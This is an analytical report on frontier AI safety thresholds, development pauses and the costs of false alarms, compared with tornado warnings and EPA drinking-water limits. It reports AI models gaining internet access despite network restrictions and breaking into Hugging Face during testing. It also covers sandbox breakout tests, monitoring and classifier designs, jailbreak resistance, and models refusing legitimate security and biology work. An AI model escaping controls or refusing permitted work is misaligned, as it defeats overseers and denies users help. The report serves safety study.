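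No published threshold required the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation and calls Anthropic's own steps towards them "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic had declared its threshold for automated research met on 10 November, but its policy's conditions for a compulsory delay probably did not hold. Amodei's remark that the companies are close suggests that Anthropic had no clear lead, and the summer's incidents make it hard to believe that every close competitor had its risks under control.

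The threshold may still have influenced Amodei. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* notes that the delay followed METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued in September for slowing capabilities growth so that work on preventing risks could keep up. But the reasons he gave in November were the security and alignment of the next model.

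Mathur reports that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it requires before training a new generation of models. The delay works like a threshold for safeguards, because training waits until they are good enough. But Amodei's stated test is whether the company is "satisfied" with its progress by January. If it isn't, it will extend the delay. Outsiders can verify that training has not started more easily than that the company was right to start it. Anthropic has reported moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixing over 18,000 security issues, but these figures measure effort, which matters less than the weaknesses that remain.

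Amodei also said that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and had limited internal use of another while testing continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this more broadly as a pause in releasing new advanced models, but also reports that Anthropic had continued to release some in recent months. According to the same report, Amodei said the setbacks had caused "costly delays".

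Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would recognise that situation and then stop. A voluntary six-week delay shows that Anthropic will give up some time for safety, but it is much weaker evidence about what the company would do if stopping meant losing its place in the industry.

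### Reviews between research, internal use and release

Internal use can reveal dangers that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations.

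OpenAI now requires safety reviews between research, internal use and external release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During research, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what the model can affect. To test the sandboxes, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees use a model for practical work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls over its actions.

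A second incident contributed to these rules. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the company's November post. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

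A stage review can stop a model that capability levels would let through. Suppose a model scores below High on every dangerous ability but ignores explicit restrictions in a fifth of its trials. The levels would require no action, but reviewers could keep the model in research. Conversely, a highly capable model may pass the review if its protections are strong.

The reviews depend heavily on OpenAI's discretion. The November post gives no pass mark and says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. In the scheme of binding and advisory levels, the reviews are a company commitment. They have a clear trigger, the move to a new stage, but a vague standard for passing.

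### How much restraint came from predefined levels

Predefined capability levels clearly explain two of the main restraints of 2026, the pause in non-compliant Astra work and the limits on Astra's cyber functions. They partly explain the wider training pauses in August, to which incidents also contributed heavily. Incidents led to the July restrictions on research and the 11-day stop in September. GPT-6.1 Astra's release depended on the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's delay depended on its leaders' judgement. More of the pauses and delays came from judgement than from predefined levels, and much of that judgement followed incidents.

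The division cannot be exact, because it depends largely on the companies' own explanations. OpenAI was also evaluating Astra only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in may have made OpenAI more willing to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability, or to pause work once it had reached that conclusion.

The levels failed to prevent the most influential incident. The High level requires safeguards before release, but the models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI says the safeguards then on its released products would have prevented the break-in. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The duty to add safeguards began too late, and the company's judgement did not make up for that.

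The Astra case is better evidence for levels. OpenAI announced a pause in the non-compliant work the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. Its framework had already committed it to safeguards while developing a Critical model, although it still had to work out the detailed security requirements. In the Hugging Face case, it acted only after another company had suffered a breach.

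By November, OpenAI had turned several of its emergency responses into standing rules for frontier models. The rules include monitoring staff whenever they use these models with tools, and training the models without live internet access. They apply even if capability tests show nothing alarming.

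## What false alarms cost at each tier

An AI company can raise a false alarm about a whole model, when it treats the model as dangerous and it is not, or about a single request, when its filters block something harmless. A company judges whole models only a few times a year, but filters on a popular product may wrongly block thousands of requests a day.

When a company wrongly designates a model as needing stricter safeguards, most of the burden falls on the company itself, through unnecessary safeguards, extra computing and delayed releases. Customers may also have to wait for the model. When a filter wrongly blocks a request, the burden falls mainly on users whose legitimate work resembles something dangerous, such as virologists and people who investigate cyber attacks. The two errors are linked because companies usually turn on strict filters after designating a model. Those filters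 will block some harmless requests even if the designation was right, and if it was wrong, none of the blocking has any benefit.

### Were the biology designations of 2025 false alarms?

Anthropic made a precautionary designation in biology for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI made one for ChatGPT agent in July. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models from that period help novices in a real laboratory.

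In one study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work on five tasks without instruction. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. These stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

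Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was most notable in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that difference was not quite statistically significant in the full group. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

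The trial was too small to show that the designations were false alarms. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The results don't confirm the designations either, because the interval also includes no help and a slight hindrance.

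The trial also did not quite match the risk the companies were assessing. Both were worried about people with some basic technical training, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It also did not include ChatGPT agent. Participants were given materials and equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, but they could work only during the sessions, and many were not skilled at getting help from AI. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

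Even a modest effect could matter if an attack would do enough damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and a success causes $100 billion of harm. The expected harm without AI is $1 billion a year, and:

harm added by AI = $1 billion × (uplift − 1)

If the uplift for a whole attack were the same as for a typical task in the trial, AI would add $420 million a year in harm. The interval runs from a reduction of $260 million to an increase of $1.62 billion. A company that waited for a statistically significant result would in effect treat this uncertain estimate as zero.

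The trial does not rule out the danger, so it gives no reason to think the companies were wrong to take precautions. Precautionary designations are meant to tolerate error, and neither designation kept a model off the market, so the main burden came from the safeguards.

### What the filters block by mistake

Anthropic's main filters against weapons are called constitutional classifiers because the company trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. An early prototype, tuned to resist attack above all else, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It increased the compute needed to run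 the model by 23.7%, and it stopped 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without it.

The errors were much more common in chemistry. In a set of real chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase. The classifiers also blocked 1.5% of the questions in a standard chemistry test and 26% of those in a much harder one. Sharma and colleagues attribute this partly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

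An average refusal rate can hide this burden. If 1% of all conversations were about chemistry, blocking 3.4% of those would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.034 percentage points. A company could truthfully report a tiny error rate while its filters regularly blocked the people who most needed the model's scientific abilities.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the older design with three newer ones. A serious weakness here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the test's eight dangerous questions.

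| Design | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 100 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 0.038% | 150 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 28 | 0.009 |
| Latest design | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the latest design needs about 1% extra computing and has a refusal rate 87% below the original's. The 87% figure comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, which was measured with a different filter and a small sample. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the older design in the table. The latest design refuses slightly more than the two before it, so its main advantages are low computing use and resistance to attack.

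The latest design applies a two-tier threshold on a small scale. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Out of a million exchanges, the first stage would flag about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, so more than 99% of the first stage's alarms end without a refusal. The first stage can be very strict because its alarms only trigger another test, which users do not notice.

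Specialists may have gained less than other users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the lightweight detector, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Constantin overstates the overhead as "a fifth of the machine", because the 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If the company monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors, and that a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

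OpenAI's 20% is far above Anthropic's 1%, but the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI's monitors check a model's reasoning and tool use throughout long tasks for signs of unauthorised access, theft or sabotage.

OpenAI incurs the 20% by looking for danger, whether or not anything goes wrong, so it doesn't measure the burden of false alarms. Each false alarm takes additional staff time and can halt the work. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens, but it said its wider effort to secure its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

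### Biologists and other researchers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set its filters to block almost all biology questions and send them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms, but that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic therefore accepted frequent small errors for one group of users rather than delay the release for everyone.

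Fable 5's filter caught very basic questions at launch. Silicon Canals complained that the model could not explain what a prion is without handing over to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". An unreviewed test on the website seconds0.pages.dev found that they blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%). This was a small test at a single moment, but the rate is so far above 0.05% that the figures for Anthropic's earlier filters clearly do not describe Fable 5 at launch.

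In August, Anthropic updated the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology requests going to the weaker model. The change mainly helped clinicians and people asking about health or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Some of these questions are correctly redirected, because the same information could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

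Sending blocked requests to another model reduces the harm of each false alarm. According to Anthropic, its next most capable model may still answer most of the requests that the safeguards block. A biologist whose request is wrongly blocked would then get help from a less capable model instead of no help, although the better model's extra capability may be why they pay for it.

Blocking can also interfere with independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. If an evaluator counts the answers from Opus 4.8, the score partly measures the wrong model. Outsiders then have less evidence for judging whether the designation that led to the filters was right.

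Users can work around an error only if they know about it. Anthropic originally limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the people affected. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make these limits visible, according to Fortune (2026). The company also warned of more false alarms while it refined the filters.

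### Security researchers

Defending a computer system often involves the same work as attacking one. An engineer who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may have to write a working attack, and someone investigating a break-in has to take apart the intruder's software.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 real requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of them had a legitimate purpose. The refusal rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading activity logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused.

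Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. When Campbell's team removed such statements from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. It is reasonable for a model to disregard these statements, because an attacker can type them too, but treating them as a sign of danger penalises honest users.

Campbell published these results in March 2026, a month after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security. They show that wrongful refusals were already common, but cannot show how much the year's new restrictions added. Later evidence consists mainly of individual cases.

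One false alarm followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, when an AI model's safeguards obstructed the company's investigation. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, says that the company's usual model refused to help, and that switching to an openly published Chinese model delayed the response. The same incident also included a miss, because OpenAI had too few safeguards on the models that broke in.

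In another case, intruders attacked OpenCode, an open-source software project, continuously for two days. 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, says that leading AI models helped investigate at first but began to refuse when the defenders uploaded code that might be malicious. OpenCode needed special access from OpenAI to continue.

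Bianco works for the security division of Cisco, which sells defensive products, and he argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can use unrestricted models. That is true only to the extent that those models are as good as the restricted ones, and he thinks the gap has mostly closed. If he is right, strict filters protect less than they used to but still slow defenders down.

### What trusted access changed

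Trusted-access schemes loosen the filters for people whose identity and work the company has checked. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) describes two schemes for security work, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Verified users of OpenAI's scheme can look for flaws, analyse malicious software and check repairs. Riskier work, such as building working attacks under controlled conditions, needs further approval.

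Anthropic has opened a similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, for biologists, the people Fable 5's filters hindered most. Those Anthropic accepts can use versions of Claude, including Mythos, with looser biology filters than the public version has.

The schemes have reduced the harm from false alarms but have not eliminated it. Special access let OpenCode continue working, but only after it had lost time during an attack. According to InternetUA, verified researchers complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, says the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models that they can download and run without anyone's approval. These complaints come from people with a commercial interest in easier access. Judging how much the schemes help would require refusal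 rates for the same users before and after verification.

Verification also replaces one kind of error with another, because a company can wrongly reject an honest applicant or accept a dishonest one. Small organisations and newcomers probably find it hardest to prove who they are, and may not apply until an attack is already under way.

### Do people stop believing repeated alarms?

False alarms may cause harm later if people learn to ignore warnings. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting and from laboratory studies of people who monitor machines.

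Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether casualties were higher in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where this share was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, because the harm from the added false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

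The study did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the comparison missed. In four surveys for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States how they responded to warnings. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether the person reported taking shelter. Residents also had little idea what that share was, and overestimated how accurate warnings were. Dow and Cutter (1998) likewise found in *Crying Wolf* that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether coastal residents left before a hurricane.

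The disagreement may come partly from the different measures. Survey respondents can misremember or exaggerate what they did, while deaths are hard to misreport but have many causes. The evidence supports the claim that false alarms can weaken responses, but not that they always do.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which people decided over many simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer advised them, with more false alarms for some groups than for others. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and their willingness to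 follow the advice.

This suggests that a company could gain more by adding a probability to a warning than by removing a few false alarms. The phrase "cannot rule out" does not include a probability.

### Graded alarms and the chance to check

Two studies bear directly on whether two levels of alarm work better than one. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a demanding tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signs of a problem. An automated monitor indicated how likely a problem was, using colours or spoken words. These graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

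*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with on-off ones. People trusted the graded alarms more, followed them more often and performed better at handling alarms and at their other task. Some participants could also check an alarm against the underlying data. Checking improved how people handled both kinds of alarm, but it made them worse at their other task only with on-off alarms, presumably because people with graded alarms could save their checking for the doubtful cases.

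AI companies and regulators are more like the participants who could check the alarms. A family that hears a tornado warning has minutes to decide, while a company that gets a worrying test result can run more tests for days or weeks. The direct danger of people ignoring alarms is therefore smaller. Wiczorek and Manzey measured the more relevant problem, which is that checking every alarm takes attention from other work. A regulator with few technical staff could spend most of its time on weak signals unless companies say how serious each one is.

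OpenAI's live monitoring is closer to the tornado case. Its staff have only half an hour to clear an alarm before they are expected to pause the work, so they cannot ignore it. But if most alarms are false, staff may start to clear them too quickly.

Participants in the experiments also learned repeatedly whether an alarm had been right. But a company may never learn whether a model it designated could have helped someone build a weapon, because its safeguards are meant to stop anyone from trying. Staff may lose faith in designations just because nothing happens, even though that is also what they would see if the safeguards were working.

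### Cheap errors and expensive ones

A false alarm at the stricter level usually costs less than one at the binding level. In workplace noise regulation, an employer whose noise is wrongly measured as reaching the lower action level pays for unnecessary hearing tests and training, while one wrongly measured as exceeding the limit may have to redesign a production line.

Cheap errors can still cost more in total. In the earlier example of 1,000 tested models, 294 harmless ones receive the light response at 2 units each, and 16 receive the heavy response at 20 units each:

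cost of light false alarms = 294 × 2 = 588

cost of heavy false alarms = 16 × 20 = 320

Even with both cut-offs in the best place, the errors that cost less individually cost nearly twice as much in total as the more expensive ones. A company that looks only at the cost of each error could easily overlook this.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on whom it affects. Blocking biology questions on Fable 5 was a light response for Anthropic, which could still sell the model to everyone else, but it left virologists unable to use the model for their work. Sending requests to a weaker model and verifying specialists both make the stricter level more tolerable, because they reduce the harm to the people most affected.

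Expensive errors at the upper level are much harder to count, because companies have designated too few models at that level to estimate how often they are wrong. OpenAI's early slowdown of work on GPT-6 Astra would have been such an error if the company had not later concluded that the model was Critical.

Companies can also correct frequent errors more quickly. Users noticed Fable 5's mistakes within days, and two months later Anthropic had a better filter. A company that delays a model unnecessarily may never find out, and if it does, it cannot recover the lost time.

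## How each tier loses trust

People can lose trust in a safety level even if it never raises a false alarm. An advisory level may conflict with what the law allows or with what instruments can measure. A company may fail to meet a level without facing consequences, or revise one just as a model approaches it. Binding levels can also lose trust, especially when they look lax or when companies treat them as permission to go up to the limit.

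### An advisory level too low to measure

In 2016 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS, the two most studied PFAS, whether alone or combined. In June 2022 it replaced that figure with interim advisories of 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA and 0.02 for PFOS. The new PFOA level was 17,500 times stricter.

EPA explained in its *Webinar on Drinking Water Health Advisories for Four PFAS* (2022) that newer studies had found health effects at much lower exposures. But most laboratories could reliably measure PFOA only down to about 4 parts per trillion, a thousand times the advisory. A utility whose tests found no PFOA couldn't tell whether its water met the advisory or exceeded it several hundredfold.

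At the time, neither PFOA nor PFOS had a federal limit, although many states had their own. ASDWA, the association of state drinking-water officials, points out in *EPA Releases Updated Interim PFOA and PFOS Health Advisories* (2022) that EPA considers only health risk when it sets an advisory, as it does with its health goals.

Utilities worried mainly about what to tell customers. Water Finance & Management's *EPA announces new drinking water health advisories for PFAS* reports that the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies (AMWA) questioned how utilities could call water safe "even when results indicate PFAS is undetectable". The American Water Works Association (AWWA) complained that EPA had ignored draft recommendations from its own expert advisers when it set the levels. EPA had published the advisories before those advisers finished their review. It expected the underlying toxicity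 values to change, though probably not enough to raise the advisory levels to measurable concentrations.

According to Bloomberg Law's *New PFAS Warnings Put Utility Reputations at Risk, Not Liability* (2022), Ashley Campbell, a lawyer for public utilities, expected the warnings to have little legal effect but thought customers would not be satisfied with hearing that an advisory isn't binding. Utilities disagreed about how to respond. AWWA's communications director recommended talking openly about the uncertainty, while an executive at American Water advised colleagues to avoid the term "forever chemicals", which he considered alarmist. PFAS can persist indefinitely, so customers who learned this elsewhere might trust a utility less for having avoided the phrase.

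EPA's advice was much milder than readers would expect from the numbers. It recommended that utilities detecting any PFOA or PFOS tell their customers, take more samples and look for ways to reduce exposure. It did not recommend bottled water just because a community's water exceeded an advisory. EPA was therefore in effect asking utilities to act at the laboratory reporting level of 4, and the published figure of 0.004 was mainly a statement about health.

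In the same announcement, EPA set the advisory for GenX, a replacement for PFOA, at 10 parts per trillion. Laboratories could measure GenX down to 5 parts per trillion, so a utility could show that it met this advisory.

### What residents knew and felt

The evidence on public confidence is thin. Berthold, McCrary and colleagues (2023), in *Let's talk about PFAS*, surveyed people across the United States and found that 45.1% had never heard of PFAS. Another 31.6% had heard of them but did not know what they were, and 97.4% did not believe that PFAS had affected their own drinking water. The survey measured awareness, not trust, but people who have never heard of PFAS can't have lost confidence because of an advisory about them. The utilities' fears of widespread alarm were probably exaggerated, at least outside contaminated areas.

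People who know that their water is contaminated may react very differently. In McKeesport, Pennsylvania, firefighting foam accidentally entered the water system. *Per and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Tap Water Following an Accidental Release* reports that every resident surveyed afterwards was worried about water quality. None reported new health problems in the 5 to 23 months after the accident, but many remained uneasy, felt excluded from decisions and said local authorities had not clearly communicated the long-term risks. Because the contamination was accidental, the study can't show how the advisories affected trust, but it suggests that people judge authorities partly by how well they explain a risk.

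### When the binding limit arrived

In April 2024 EPA set legal limits of 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS. That limit matched the laboratory reporting level and was a thousand times the 2022 advisory level for PFOA. EPA also set limits of 10 parts per trillion each for GenX and two other PFAS, and a separate rule for certain mixtures. The GenX limit equaled its advisory level.

Setting a measurable, enforceable level did not end the argument over PFAS. AWWA and AMWA challenged the rule in court that June, although both had supported EPA's decision to develop a national regulation (AWWA (2024)).

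The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and would withdraw the other limits. According to the timeline in the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA then asked a federal appeals court to strike down the parts it no longer wanted, arguing that the agency had not followed the required procedure for public comment. The court refused in January 2026, and in March it refused to put that part of the case on hold.

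EPA proposed both changes on 18 May 2026. Utilities would have to apply for the extra two years, and those with more than 12 parts per trillion of PFOA or PFOS in their water would have to lower that level to qualify. Environmental groups and residents of affected communities immediately attacked the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*. Neither rule was final on 21 November (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the 2024 limits still stood.

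Someone with GenX in her tap water has heard that 10 parts per trillion is the safe level for a lifetime, then that it is the legal limit, and then that the limit may disappear. EPA's argument to the court was about procedure, so she has learned nothing new about whether the water is safe. She could reasonably conclude that the limit depends on who runs the agency.

The best defence of the 2022 advisory is that EPA was honest about the health risk. Setting the advisory at 4 because laboratories could not measure lower levels would have implied that water at 3.9 was safe, which EPA's own evidence contradicted. The agency could have avoided much of the confusion by presenting its practical level of 4 as prominently as the health figure and explaining why the two differed.

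Anthropic's recommendations to the AI industry create a similar conflict, because they call for more than the company itself commits to. Withdrawing the recommendations would make Anthropic look more consistent, but it would hide the gap between what the company recommends and what it commits to.

### Commitments that nobody checks

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They credited a company with an indicator only if it had published evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the scores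 on which they disagreed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the cases, so small differences between companies mean little.

The companies did worst at showing that they protected their models' weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure fits the individual results better. Three companies met two of the three indicators. If the other two that scored above zero met one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%.

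A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring was also generous in places. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produced either.

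Uncertainty about whether companies keep their voluntary commitments is a reason for distrust. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments and no penalty for ignoring them. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that guards its weights well but says nothing from one that doesn't guard them at all. Wang and colleagues recommend that, about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did and what they changed because of it.

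Companies' 2024 Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they included a promise to publish a safety framework. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute compared companies and found no public framework from Z.ai, a Chinese company that had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The institute found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba either, but those companies had not signed. Meta published a framework but left out how its threat scenarios might be carried out, saying the details could help attackers. That is a reasonable explanation for withholding details, but it wouldn't justify publishing no framework.

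### Grades for the whole industry

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Four companies appear near the top of both assessments:

| Company | White House commitments with public evidence, end of 2024 | Index: overall, July 2026 | Index: safety frameworks | Index: existential safety |
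|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google (index: Google DeepMind) | 77% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | F |

Wang and colleagues checked companies against a fixed list of promises, while the index's reviewers judged how responsibly companies behave, including on matters where they had promised nothing. A company could keep all its promises and still get a poor grade because the promises were weak. The institute also campaigns on AI risk and has publicly condemned Anthropic, so readers may want to look at the reasons for a grade as well as the grade itself.

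The index is meant to supply some of the missing consequences by damaging the reputations of companies that do badly, though a company can tolerate a low grade far more easily than a court order. The index may have made companies slightly more open. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had joined the previous edition's survey for the first time. There is also a precedent outside AI, an index of technology companies' respect for users' rights. Research cited by Wang and colleagues found that its scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information.

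### A standard revised just before a launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which excluded sophisticated and state-backed insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3.

The revision changed what Anthropic had to do for models that needed ASL-3, but not which models needed it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer who could get access to a model's weights. Under the new wording, Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop that engineer.

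Critics can reasonably suspect that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not meet the original in time. Defenders can reply that early standards were guesses. Anthropic wrote ASL-3 before any model needed it, and a company learns which parts of a standard are vague or poorly targeted when it first tries to apply them. ASL-3 mainly concerns attackers with modest resources, who are unlikely to have a spy inside the company. Keeping an unworkable rule could also tempt staff to claim they had met it.

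Anthropic's earlier admissions give this reply some support. In a passage of its policy quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the company wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But that uncertainty concerned how dangerous a model had to be to reach the threshold, not how well Anthropic should protect it, so it does little to explain the change about insiders. Anthropic was also not especially lax about insider threats by the industry's standards, since it was the only company for which Wang and colleagues had found public evidence of a programme against them.

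### Telling a correction from a moved target

Outsiders can only infer a company's motives for revising a standard, and timing is one clue. A change announced long before a model approaches the threshold is less suspicious than one made the week before a launch. But timing can mislead, because companies often discover a standard's faults when they first have to apply it.

As an invented example, suppose that half of all revisions are honest corrections and half are made for convenience, and that 50% of the convenient ones come within two weeks of a launch. If only 10% of honest corrections come that late, a late revision has an 83% chance of being one of convenience:

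0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83

If launches also prompt honest corrections, so that 30% of honest corrections come late, the chance falls to about 63%. The timing of the May 2025 revision therefore justifies questions but is weak evidence of bad faith.

The reasons a company gives are more informative. A company correcting a mistake should be able to say what it has learned, and its reason should still make sense if no launch were near. For example, EPA could point to new health studies when it tightened its PFOA advisory in 2022. If a company could not finish the work in time, that is a reason to delay the launch or admit a shortfall, but it is not evidence that the original standard was wrong.

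Repeated revisions in the same direction can also reduce trust. Honest guesses about where to set a threshold should sometimes turn out too lax and sometimes too strict. If each revision were independent and equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, the chance of four in a row loosening them would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. Real revisions are not independent, since one discovery can affect several rules, but a long run in one direction still needs explaining.

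Outside review before a change takes effect is probably the most useful sign that the change can be trusted. Eighteen months after EPA announced that it wanted to withdraw some of its PFAS limits, those limits were still in force, because the agency had to persuade a court or go through public comment. Anthropic, by contrast, could rewrite ASL-3 without asking anyone outside the company. A company that wanted to be believed could have outsiders review a change first, or apply it only to later models. It could also say whether the current model meets both the old standard and the new one.

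According to the July index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The reviewers call this "moving goalposts" and say it has undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the finding as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

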